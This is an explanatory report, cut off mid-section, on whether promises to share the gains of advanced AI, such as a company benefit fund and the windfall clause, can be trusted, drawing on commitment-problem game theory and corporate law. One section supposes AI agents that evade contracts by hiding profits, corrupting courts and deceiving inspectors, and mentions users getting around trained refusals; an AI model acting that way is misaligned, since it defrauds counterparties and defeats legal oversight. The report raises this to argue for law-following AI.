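# Can promises to share the benefits of advanced AI be trusted by people who have no say over it?

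## What is promised, to whom, and in place of what

Benefit sharing means giving other people part of the gains from advanced AI, as money, access to the AI systems, or resources such as computing power. In this debate, advanced AI means systems that can do many intellectual tasks better and faster than most humans. If only a few companies and governments come to hold such systems, they stand to gain a great deal of wealth and power. Clare, Manning and Dennis report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the UN's AI Advisory Body and leading companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have called for sharing the gains. Most recipients will have no say in how the technology is built or used, so they will have to trust the promise or find a way to hold the companies and governments to it.

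For example, in October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add more as the company grows. The money might go to charities or, in the company's words, as "direct distributions to specific populations".

Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio loses her job to AI software and has been counting on this fund, and the board then drops the plan. She has no contract with Anthropic, and nobody has named her as a beneficiary. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it never gave up the shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests, but only stockholders can sue over that balance. According to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software vendor,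 they need to hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. Experts in an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, add that the company has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. The bookkeeper can only complain, seek publicity and vote in the next election. That may well be enough today, while the company still needs customers and friendly lawmakers, but it is less clear that it would be enough against a company many times richer.

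### The terms

In this report, the promisor is the party that holds advanced AI and offers a share of the gains, and the recipient is the party that receives the offer. Benefit sharing resembles a Christmas bonus, where the staff get money but the owner still runs the shop. Decision rights are a recognised power to make, block or help make decisions about the development, use or ownership of AI. A flat owner who votes on whether her building gets a new roof has decision rights over the roof, even if the building never earns her any money.

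An external check is a person or body outside the promisor that can penalize it, such as a court, an electorate, a rival or a foreign state. A health inspector is an external check on a restaurant. Enforcement power is the recipient's ability, with or without a vote, to penalize the promisor for breaking the promise or prevent it from doing so. A garage has enforcement power when it can keep a car until the customer pays.

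An external check on an AI company does not always give the bookkeeper enforcement power. A court does so only if the law lets her bring a case there, and a rival firm or a foreign government may hurt the company badly for reasons that have nothing to do with her. The external checks are not especially strong either. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders acknowledged that laws and norms had yet to limit AI developers from outside as they limit the makers of other powerful technologies. Three years later, US policymakers were still weighing greater oversight, according to a Reuters report on the share pledge in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

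A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept, because when the time comes, keeping it will suit the promisor or breaking it will be impossible. A tourist who hires a bicycle and leaves a passport at the desk has made one, and so has a neighbour who offers to water your plants in July and needs you to water hers in August. The promisor's sincerity matters little, since even a habitual thief would probably return the bicycle to get the passport back.

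### Four kinds of recipient

Companies most openly court the citizens of the leading state. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk pledged one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America", without further details. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) valued the pledge at about $10.7 billion for some 73 million children, or roughly $146 each.

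Citizens may give their consent in return. The same article reports the pledges alongside two polls, in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and about 73% of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. Neither Musk nor Anthropic attached any condition to the gift, so this is not a bargain. Still, these recipients can vote for the people who write the laws that bind the promisor. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US sovereign wealth fund, which would write sharing into law. A voter who is content with a pledge has less reason to use her vote to press for such a law.

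Workers who lose their jobs overlap with the citizens but are in a weaker position. Anthropic gives disruption in the labour market as its main example of what the fund might address. Another Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries. A trade union might drop its objections to automation in return for payments to the members who will lose their jobs. But workers have leverage over an employer because they can stop work, and they lose that leverage along with the job. After a few years, the payments would depend on the goodwill of a company that no longer needs them as workers.

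Foreign states may be asked for more. Clare and colleagues list several reasons for a leading state to share benefits with others, two of which involve getting something in return: it could make access to AI conditional on common safety standards, and it could calm a dangerous race by making "losing" seem less bad. A state that accepts may have to police dangerous systems at home, or slow or abandon its own AI programme. That last concession is hard to reverse because engineers emigrate and computing equipment goes out of date. A government that changed its mind after five years would restart well behind where it stopped. Some governments also want their own AI programme more than a share of the profits, and Clare and colleagues accept that profit-sharing may do little for a country that aims to shape the technology itself.

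Unlike the other groups, rival firms can buy a share of the benefits. Google builds models that compete with Anthropic's and also owns 13.4% of the company. Amazon owns 14.6%. These figures come from Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article written partly by a bot and based on the final prospectus. The two firms' class of stock carries the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. A lagging firm could conceivably go further and stop racing in return for a share of the leader's profits. Google has made no such bargain, and competition authorities would probably object to one.

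### Where benefit sharing becomes power sharing

Writing on AI diplomacy often separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient enough to shift it. Examples of power sharing include providing offensive military technology or a veto over the release of the next system. The distinction matters most when the provider wants a large sacrifice from the recipient. If the United States asked China to stop work on the most advanced systems, money might not be enough, because Beijing would have to consider that Washington could end the payments once China had stopped.

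Even those who draw this line call it fuzzy, with good reason. It depends on how much a gift changes the relationship between provider and recipient, and the same kind of gift can change it a little or a lot. It also depends on the recipient's resources relative to the provider's. Suppose a provider has ten times the recipient's resources. AI then multiplies the provider's resources by ten, and the provider shares enough to double the recipient's. The recipient is twice as well off, but the ratio between them has grown from 10:1 to about 50:1. A very generous benefit-sharing programme can therefore coincide with a steep loss of relative power.

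One form of benefit sharing is access to a model that runs on the provider's own servers. The recipient sends questions and gets answers, and the provider can monitor the traffic, slow it down or cut it off. The gain may be enormous while the connection lasts, and a government that used the model for military planning would certainly be stronger, but only for as long as the provider allowed it access. If a country rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around the model, the threat of disconnection becomes more serious each year, and the provider gains leverage it did not have before. Clare and colleagues name this kind of dependency as a problem for states that want self-determination, and note that a leading state with geopolitical aims may count it as an advantage. So this form of benefit sharing may well shift power toward the provider.

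Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power of their own can run the model. Once a provider has handed the weights over, it cannot get them back, so the recipient no longer depends on the provider keeping a promise. If the model is at the frontier, this is power sharing by any definition. But the weights lose value over time, because the recipient has no claim on the next model, which may be much better. A provider could also hand over a model several generations old. According to Clare and colleagues, openly available models have already been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries, so the weights of an old system might add very little to what the recipient could already get for free.

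Non-voting shares look like a clear case of benefit without power. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, Class N shares match the ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion. They have no vote unless the law requires one, and they generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, so it will not vote.

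The missing vote matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Everyone who bought Class A shares could vote together and still lose to the founders. A shareholder's real advantage is owning property that courts protect and that he can sell. That is valuable to Google, but it does nothing for the bookkeeper, because a subsidiary of the company that made the promise holds the public's shares.

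An irrevocable income is harder to classify as either a benefit or a share of power. Money is the standard example of a mere benefit, and a modest annual payment to a poor country would not change the balance of power. But if the payment were large enough, and the provider really could not stop it, the recipient could buy chips, hire researchers, arm itself or lobby the provider's government. The payment would then be a form of power sharing, though no particular sum marks the change. Restrictions on spending also affect when that change happens. Anthropic has said that none of the equity in its fund will go to lobbying or political giving, which is a sensible rule for a company that might otherwise use a charity for political ends. A similar rule for recipients would keep their income from becoming influence. Even an "irrevocable" income may not be secure, since the provider's government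 may be able to freeze an account that the provider itself cannot touch.

An advisory seat can look like power without giving its holder any. A leading state could invite others to propose safety tests for its models, or to join a working group on the ethics of military automation. If the host can ignore the advice, the seat is a benefit that provides information and some prestige, whereas a veto would make it a decision right. A seat whose holder can see internal documents and publish objections falls between the two. She can't stop anything, but she may learn of a broken promise early enough for someone else to act. That gives her a small amount of enforcement power, which is more than most recipients have.

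### Votes and leverage

Decision rights and enforcement power often go together, but a board seat can provide the first without the second. Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, is the usual warning. When it sold itself to Unilever in 2000, the terms left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Unilever later replaced the brand's chief executive and spun the business off. The board had a recognised right to decide certain things, but short of a lawsuit, it had nothing to withhold from an owner who disagreed. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts only three companies that have ever installed mission guardians able to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats Ben & Jerry's as the spectacular failure among them.

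Anthropic's suppliers are in the reverse position. Several hold only shares without a general vote, yet they have contracts that govern when the company can draw on their financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if equipment rent goes unpaid. Zinner observes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that there is no evidence so far of a supplier using them to put pressure on the company. Suppliers have leverage because Anthropic cannot train or run its models without what they provide. A country that makes the chips or hosts the data centres has the same kind of leverage, at least for as long as the company cannot get them elsewhere, but the bookkeeper in Ohio does not.

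## Why a promise can lose its force when power shifts

Voters, trade unions and foreign governments have leverage over an AI company only while it needs something from them. A company that wants permits, customers and political calm today may not need them in ten years, when most of the promised gains from AI would arrive.

Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain if people believed the promise, but nobody does, because anyone can see that the promisor will do better by breaking it once it has what it wanted. This can happen even when the promisor is sincere at the time of the promise.

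### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining during the Cold War, saw that a negotiator can gain by having fewer options. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes his line that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim promises not to, and may well mean it, but the promise is worthless because he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim make himself vulnerable by confessing to some disgraceful act, which the kidnapper could expose if the victim talked.

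Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government's best plan can stop being the best once people have acted on it. For example, a government promises inventors a patent so that they will spend years on a new drug. Once the drug exists, the public would be better off if anybody could copy it, so the best policy is then to cancel the patent, even if the promise was sincere. Inventors who see this coming will not invest. A company that offers the public a share of its profits in return for permission to build data centres is in the same position as the government. Once the data centres are running, its best plan is to keep the money.

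Neither of these cases depends on anyone growing stronger, but the political scientist James Fearon considered one that does. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. One of his answers is that states bluff about their strength. Another is that they cannot trust each other to honour the settlement, especially when one of them is growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power it takes for this distrust to lead to war.

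To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose two states divide an income of 1 every year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Either can start a war, which would destroy a fifth of that value and give the winner the rest. At present each would win half the time, so a war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to each of them. Now suppose State A expects a new technology to raise its chance of winning to 90% next year. War would then be worth 7.2 to it.

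State A wants to buy State B off, and it can hand over all of this year's income, which is 1. But from next year on, A will never settle for less than the 7.2 it could get by fighting, so B can count on at most 2.8 of all later income, which is worth about 2.5 today. A's best believable offer is therefore about 3.5. B can get 4 by attacking now, so it attacks, and the war destroys a fifth of the income they could have shared. B would have kept the peace if A's chance of winning had risen only to 80%, because A's best believable offer would then have been 4.2. It would also have kept the peace if the rise to 90% had taken two years, with 80% as the halfway point. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting.

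The speed of the shift matters a great deal, and it is one of the most disputed questions about AI. Recipients have time to bargain repeatedly if a lead builds up over twenty years, but may get only one chance if it arrives in eighteen months. *Rationalist explanations for war* is now a standard reference in that debate. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for instance, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops systems far beyond human ability.

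Most recipients of benefit sharing cannot start a war, but many have other leverage that they may later lose. Legislators can still tax AI profits and a foreign state can still run its own AI programme, though a private citizen has only a vote. If recipients expect the promisor to become more powerful than they are, they have a reason to use their leverage early, even if a kept promise would have been better for everyone.

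Ordinary business partners solve the problem with a contract, because a court will make the stronger one pay. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002) offers an explanation of why rulers and citizens do not do the same. The state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce one against the state or whichever group controls it. Citizens' promises to a ruler are also hard to enforce. A ruler might agree to step down in return for a pension, but once he has stepped down, he cannot make the citizens pay it.

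Today, courts can seize an AI company's bank accounts. Acemoglu's point about unenforceable promises therefore applies to the company only to the extent that the government comes to depend on it or it becomes strong enough to ignore a judgment. The point applies directly to a government that controls advanced AI and promises foreigners part of the gains.

In Acemoglu's model, a ruler can take everything that citizens produce for the market. Citizens can respond only by moving their work somewhere he cannot tax, so a patient ruler takes less to keep them producing. But the ruler also has some income from natural resources, which requires nobody's cooperation, and he keeps all of it in every bargain Acemoglu works out. Profits from AI systems that have replaced workers would be a lot like that resource income, because they would not depend on those workers' cooperation.

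### The largest share a promisor will keep paying

A simple repeated game shows how much a promisor will pay when self-interest is its only reason to keep a promise. The promisor has promised to give away a share s of its yearly income Y. If it breaks the promise, the recipients can cost it an amount L in every later year, through means such as boycotts, taxes or lawsuits. The discount factor d measures how much the promisor cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to it now.

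A promisor that keeps its word has (1 − s)Y every year. One that breaks it has the whole of Y this year and Y − L in every year after that. So breaking the promise saves sY a year from now on and costs L a year from next year on. Over an endless run of years the savings are worth sY/(1 − d) today and the losses dL/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays when

dL ≥ sY

and the largest share that the promisor will go on paying is dL/Y.

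Suppose yearly income Y is 100, the yearly loss L after breaking the promise is 20, and the discount factor d is 0.9. The largest share that can credibly be promised is then 18%. At that share, keeping the promise is worth 82 a year, and breaking it is worth 100 now and 80 a year afterwards. Both come to 820 after discounting. A promise of 10% is credible because keeping it is worth 900, but a promise of 30% is not, because keeping it is worth only 700.

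Now suppose that AI raises the promisor's income to 1,000. It also makes the promisor harder to hurt, because it needs fewer workers, has more lawyers and can do without the customers who boycott it, and L falls to 5. The largest credible share drops to 0.45%. A promisor that had pledged 18% when it was small would gain about 1,755 by breaking its promise, which is more than a year's income.

| | Income (Y) | Yearly loss if it reneges (L) | Largest credible share | Yearly payment |
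|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 18% | 18 |
| Ten times richer, same loss | 1,000 | 20 | 1.8% | 18 |
| Ten times richer, harder to hurt | 1,000 | 5 | 0.45% | 4.5 |
| Ten times richer, loss grows with income | 1,000 | 200 | 18% | 180 |

In the last column, the largest payment is dL, which does not depend on Y. A pledge of "5% of our profits" suggests a sum that will grow with the company, but self-interest alone supports a payment that depends on how much harm the recipients can do. If the harm they can do stays the same while the company grows tenfold, the recipients get none of the growth.

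The bottom row describes recipients whose power to hurt the promisor grows as fast as its income, so the share stays at 18%. For example, a country that hosts a fifth of a company's computers might cut its income by a fifth by switching them off, whether the company earns 100 or 1,000. The power of a tax authority that can still collect also grows with the company's income. A boycott by laid-off workers does not become more powerful in this way, because those workers buy about as much as they did before, or less.

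The promise can also fail before the shift arrives. Suppose everyone knows the year in which income will jump to 1,000 and L will fall to 5, and the promised share is 17%. In the last year before the jump, the promisor owes 17. It will stop paying next year in any case, so paying now only delays punishment by a year. That year of punishment would cost it only 5, or 4.5 in today's money, so it stops paying a year early, while its income is still small and the recipients could still cost it 20 a year. Two years before the jump, it still pays the 17, because doing so avoids a punishment of 20 the next year, worth 18 in today's money.

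The value of d depends on who is making the decision. In Acemoglu's model, a ruler who may lose his position at any time has less reason to restrain himself, because someone else might enjoy the rewards. Similarly, a chief executive who cares only about his own years in office, and who has a one-in-five chance of losing the job each year, would value next year's dollar at 72 cents instead of 90, and the largest share would fall from 18% to 14.4%. This is slightly awkward for people who want AI companies to be able to fire their leaders. But Acemoglu's rulers lose power at random. If the recipients could remove an executive for breaking the promise, that threat would add to L.

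Some laboratory evidence supports this reasoning. The experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* varied how far players could commit themselves, and players with more ways to commit broadly reached better outcomes for the group. This held even when only some players could commit, or when the group had to hand political power to someone else to make use of the commitment. However, the players were students in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to a company with a trillion-dollar valuation.

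The game leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions make the recipients' position look stronger than it is. It assumes that they will punish a broken promise together, and Acemoglu starts with the same assumption about his citizens. In practice, a boycott hurts the people who join it. If the bookkeeper refused to use the company's software, she might find it harder to get work, and the company would not notice. The game also assumes that everyone sees when the promise is broken. A promisor that wanted to save money would be more likely to delay a payment, change the definition of profit or attach new conditions than to break the promise openly, and each step might be too small for anyone to organise against. Even within the game, 18% is a ceiling, and a promisor can pay 2% if that is all the recipients expect and insist on.

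The game also leaves out reasons a promise might be kept. A promisor may keep its word out of goodwill. Payments may also raise L, since people with an income can hire lawyers and fund campaigns. And the game treats L as a known number, though nobody can say how vulnerable an AI company will be in 2036. A promisor that doesn't know L may prefer to keep paying rather than find out by breaking its promise.

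### When power shifts, and when people change

Patell and Guest, who work at the AI policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a graver promise than a share of profits. They suppose that the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning a lead so large that it could get its way against all others and keep doing so. Fearing this, other states might consider a preventive war, so Washington would want to convince them that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be possible, but that fear of one could still be dangerous.

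Of the two difficulties they describe, the repeated game illustrates the power shift problem. A penalty that binds the promisor today may be trivial after AI has made it far richer and stronger. A fine of $10 billion would hurt almost any company now, but a company that earned $10 trillion a year would make that much in less than nine hours.

The type shift problem is that the promisor's aims can change. In game theory, a state's "type" is what it privately wants, and the standard theory of signals assumes that this never changes. But governments lose elections, and people who stay in office can come to want different things. Patell and Guest add that other states may expect the worst, because nobody in government has ever held as much power as advanced AI could give them, so there is no record of how they behave with it.

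Their appendix shows that even a small doubt can make a promise fail to prevent war. Suppose the other state would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 100 by being at the mercy of a hostile superpower. It will hold back only if it puts the chance of the superpower becoming hostile at 10% or less, however sincere the present government is. Most recipients of benefits can accept more doubt because they give up less. A state that abandons an AI programme worth 80 to it, in return for payments worth 100, should refuse if it thinks the chance of a broken promise is above 20%. A citizen who gives up nothing can accept a very doubtful promise, because at worst she ends up where she started.

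Small risks also add up over the years. If there is only a 3% chance each year that new leaders will abandon a promise, it has about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. Companies change hands more easily than countries do. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's from its shareholders in 2000, for example.

Growth in the promisor's power and a change in who is in charge call for different protection. A promisor of good character might keep its word however rich it became, but this helps only while the same people remain in charge. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but they concede that even these people might act differently in such a different position. A large enough penalty works on a greedy successor as well as on a generous founder, but it has to stay large enough as the promisor grows.

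### Why paying in advance proves little

A promisor might try to show that it is serious by paying something now, such as $1 billion, before it has to. Economists call such a payment a sunk cost, because the payer loses it whatever happens later. Sunk costs can be good evidence of intentions when they would be too expensive for a promisor that doesn't intend to keep its word. Patell and Guest argue that in this case an insincere promisor will find them cheaper than a sincere one would.

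In a simple example, a war would cost the leading state 10. An aggressive leader would gain 50 by dominating others, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. The restrained leader will pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader will pay up to 60, because he avoids the cost of the war and can dominate others afterwards. The aggressive leader will therefore match any payment the restrained one is willing to make, so no payment distinguishes them. Asking for a larger payment doesn't help, because the restrained leader drops out first. Later costs that the promisor bears whatever he does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, don't distinguish them either, for the same reason.

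The argument applies quite directly to benefits. Suppose that being left alone by regulators is worth 100 to an AI company before it shares anything. It is then worth 95 to an honest company that intends to give away 5%, and 100 to a cheat that intends to give away nothing, so the cheat will match any donation the honest company would make to be left alone.

Donations differ from the sunk costs of diplomacy because the recipients keep the money. A company that gives $1 billion to retraining schemes has helped some people even if it gives nothing more. A donor who cares about those people will mind the expense less than a cynic would, so a gift may be weak evidence of sincerity. It would be strong evidence only if it were larger than everything a cynic stood to gain by giving it, and few companies will give that much.

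Patell and Guest use the term "tying hands" for a cost that a promisor bears only if it breaks its word. L in the repeated game is one such cost. Even an aggressive leader will keep the promise if the penalty is at least as large as what he would gain by breaking it. The recipients still don't learn whether he is sincere, but they don't need to. A deposit held by a third party works the same way, though Patell and Guest doubt that any politically feasible sum would be big enough.

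### What carries over from war to benefits

A promise to share money is easier to keep than a promise not to dominate the world. A state that promises not to dominate gives up everything it could take from other states, so the penalty for breaking the promise has to be enormous. A promisor that shares 2% of its income would gain only that 2% by breaking its promise, so a modest penalty may be enough. A missed payment is also easier to notice than a secret weapons programme, although the income used to calculate the payment may be easy to hide.

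On the other hand, recipients of benefits have less to threaten with. The leading state in *Demonstrating Restraint* makes its promise because it fears a war, possibly a nuclear one. Nobody will start a war over benefits that were promised but not shared, so L is smaller too. Which effect is larger depends on the recipient. China could demand a share of the gains with some prospect of getting it, but Malawi probably could not.

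Patell and Guest doubt that concern for its reputation would make a leader keep its word, and their doubts apply with little change to promises made to foreign recipients. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if doing so made Americans better off. Other states usually punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it again, which works only while that state still needs them. Patell and Guest think a country that broke its word would still suffer from being hated, but they judge this too weak a deterrent to rely on. Citizens of the leading state are better able to hold it to its promises, as long as their elections still decide who governs.

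They are more hopeful when the future balance of power is uncertain. Other states may doubt that the United States will ever get a decisive lead, or may expect to catch up within a few years, so the promise only has to reassure them for a while. A state like France might likewise treat benefit payments as temporary support until its own industry recovers. The bookkeeper is not going to catch up with an AI company. If her occupation has gone for good, she needs the payments for the rest of her life, and a promise to pay for that long is much harder to make believable.

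### Agents that would break the law

Agreements signed before advanced AI arrives could also become easier to break once companies and states can act through AI agents instead of people. An accountant whose boss tells her to hide money from creditors can refuse, tell a journalist or testify in court, and the fear of prison gives her a reason to. An AI agent that will break the law whenever this helps its owner offers none of these protections. This worry is part of the case for law-following AI, the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers should build AI agents to obey human laws.

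Two leading AI firms, Alder and Birch, might agree to split their future profits so that neither has to race and cut corners on safety. Suppose Birch then builds a very capable agent and tells it to maximise the value of Birch's shares. The agent could set up a second agent that earns money elsewhere and pays Birch's shareholders directly. The money would never pass through Birch, so Alder would have nothing to seize even if it found out. The first agent might also corrupt the courts, or make a lawsuit so expensive that Alder gives up. Birch's directors need not have ordered any of this, and perhaps could not have prevented it. Alder can foresee this before signing, so it will probably refuse the deal, and both firms will keep racing.

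In the repeated game, agents like these reduce L because courts are less able to enforce the promise. They also reduce the income that recipients can see. If a company has promised 5% of a profit of 1,000 and its agents route 900 of it elsewhere, the recipients get 5 instead of 50, while the accounts still show that the company paid the promised 5%.

Crooked companies have hidden money for centuries without AI, so the difference AI makes is partly one of degree. The argument also depends on developers building agents that will break the law, which they have good commercial reasons not to do. But as Patell and Guest point out, nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably refuse a given kind of request, and users often find ways around the refusals that developers train in. Inspections would not settle the matter either, since a firm that would cheat without inspectors has strong reasons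 to deceive them.

AI might instead make promises easier to believe. Early writers imagined AI systems that could read one another's source code and check whether a promise was genuine, which no human negotiator can do. The LessWrong post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is cautious about this possibility. Today's systems are large, messy and hard to interpret, so their promises may be no easier to check than a person's. Even a system that rebuilt itself to be readable could have arranged beforehand for something in the outside world to undermine its promise.

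A stronger ability to make binding commitments would not always help recipients. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the dangers of commitment. For example, a company that could bind itself to pay pensions to the people it put out of work could also bind itself to leave any country that taxed it.

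## The windfall clause and the difficulty of enforcing it

A company that wants people to believe its promise to share profits can sign a contract while those profits are still hypothetical. The most fully worked-out contract of this kind is the windfall clause, which binds an AI firm to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the idea in detail.

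A firm with a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning trillions gives up little by promising to share some of them, and in the meantime the promise may please customers, recruits and politicians. Once the firm expects the money, the same promise is expensive and it will probably not sign, even though its signature would matter most then. O'Keefe and colleagues also infer that, because directors must look after their shareholders, a firm's willingness to sign is some evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

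### What a firm would owe

The amount a firm owes under the clause depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. Their suggested rates work like income tax bands, so a firm pays each rate only on the profit within that band. They offer the rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

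Suppose that world output is a round $120 trillion and that a firm earns 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, in one year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this band, in dollars | Rate | Owed on a profit of $2.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
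| Above 10% | Everything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The firm owes $250.8 billion, or about 10% of its profit. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is about $31 each. The bookkeeper in Ohio could not live on it, though a family of five in Malawi would notice $155. Even a firm that earned a tenth of world output would owe only about $270 per person. But the same $250.8 billion would pay five million laid-off workers $50,000 each, so the effect of the money depends heavily on who receives it.

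The 1% band is largely for practice. A firm earning $150 billion would owe $300 million, and paying that would make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never intended to be bound by the contract. The recipients would also have time to set up an organisation before the sums became very large. In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached even this band.

### Who could go to court

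Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so the firm would sign its contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several possible distributors. A panel of experts could give grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar, and an outside body could sue the panel if it strayed from its purpose. Alternatively, a trust could hold the money for every living person. Any of these beneficiaries could take the trustees to court for mismanaging the money, but only the distributor could sue the firm.

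Judges often refuse to enforce a promise of a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce a windfall clause, either because the distributor does something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity, or because people have relied on the promise. Many American courts are especially willing to enforce promises to charities.

The clause gives recipients no decision rights. O'Keefe and colleagues leave aside who should control advanced AI, and they recommend non-voting shares when discussing payment in shares. Recipients rely on the distributor to enforce the clause by suing, and the value of that right depends on what a court would order.

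### Why directors may sign

Most large American companies that might sign would be subject to Delaware law, which requires directors to act in the company's interests. Delaware courts let companies give to charity but expect the gifts to be reasonable. For guidance, they look to the tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. At the rates above, a firm's donations would pass 10% once its profit reached about 1.9% of world output.

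O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed. Their example is a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in 2010 dollars, which would then owe about $488 billion every year forever. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them had an expected cost of about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the biggest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth very little by today's standards. Granting them was reasonable then, even though he later made over $5 billion from them.

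They add that a shareholder who objected would have about three years from the signing to sue, so a challenge after the money arrived would probably come too late. These points concern shareholders who want to stop a willing firm from paying, which matters because a promise is worthless if the law forbids the firm to keep it. But the commitment problem concerns a firm that no longer wants to pay, and the distributor needs rather different law to enforce the promise against it.

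Firms might also sign to keep governments friendly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers would be less inclined to overtax or seize a firm that had promised to share its windfall. They do not want the clause to replace taxation, and they would let a well-designed global tax supersede it. Still, voters who dropped their demand for a tax because a firm had signed would be making a bad trade, since a tax authority can seize assets, while a distributor has to win a lawsuit first. The best reply is that a national tax would mostly help citizens of the firm's host country, whereas the clause could pay people in countries that cannot tax the firm.

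### Ways out of the contract

A firm could move its profits to a sister company that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. A firm might also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor could collect. But company law lets firms pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, and a binding clause would create a debt.

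Selling the technology is a more serious problem. Suppose a firm's AI systems are worth $9 trillion, and its shareholders would keep $3 trillion of that after payments under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the firm would gain nothing by selling to an unbound buyer for less than $9 trillion, because the price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it. If the buyer paid $9 trillion or more, the distributor would lose nothing.

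This works if the whole price reaches the firm, but a buyer can pay part of it to others. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge's study of how the clause would fare in English courts, describes a buyer that pays the firm a regular sum just below the trigger and pays the rest directly to the firm's shareholders. The buyer and the shareholders can then divide the money that the distributor would have received. The firm could also transfer its patents and software to another company with the same owners, and pay so much to license them back that it never shows a profit.

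The report also raises the possibility that investors would avoid firms that had signed. One suggested remedy is to give new shareholders a claim on profits that ranks ahead of the clause. But if that means exempting their shares from the clause, the firm gains another way to avoid paying. A start-up that signed when it had 100 shares, and later issued 9,900 exempt ones, would owe payments on only 1% of its profits.

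O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a firm that defies the law outright. A firm with large obligations under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and they accept that it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest picking courts in stable countries, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor part-ownership of the firm and access to any AI system that could help the firm in court. Sharing the AI system is an ingenious idea, but it also depends on the firm keeping its promise.

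To show why the clause might be needed, O'Keefe and colleagues quote a paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote with two of them, which warns that in very turbulent times "pre-existing agreements might fray". That warning also applies to the windfall clause, which would be a pre-existing agreement by then. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every loophole, and they say their project cannot secure the survival of the rule of law.

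### What a court could order

Even if the courts work normally, they may not be able to do much for the distributor. Bridge, who was a law student when he wrote, came to see this as the clause's most serious weakness in English law.

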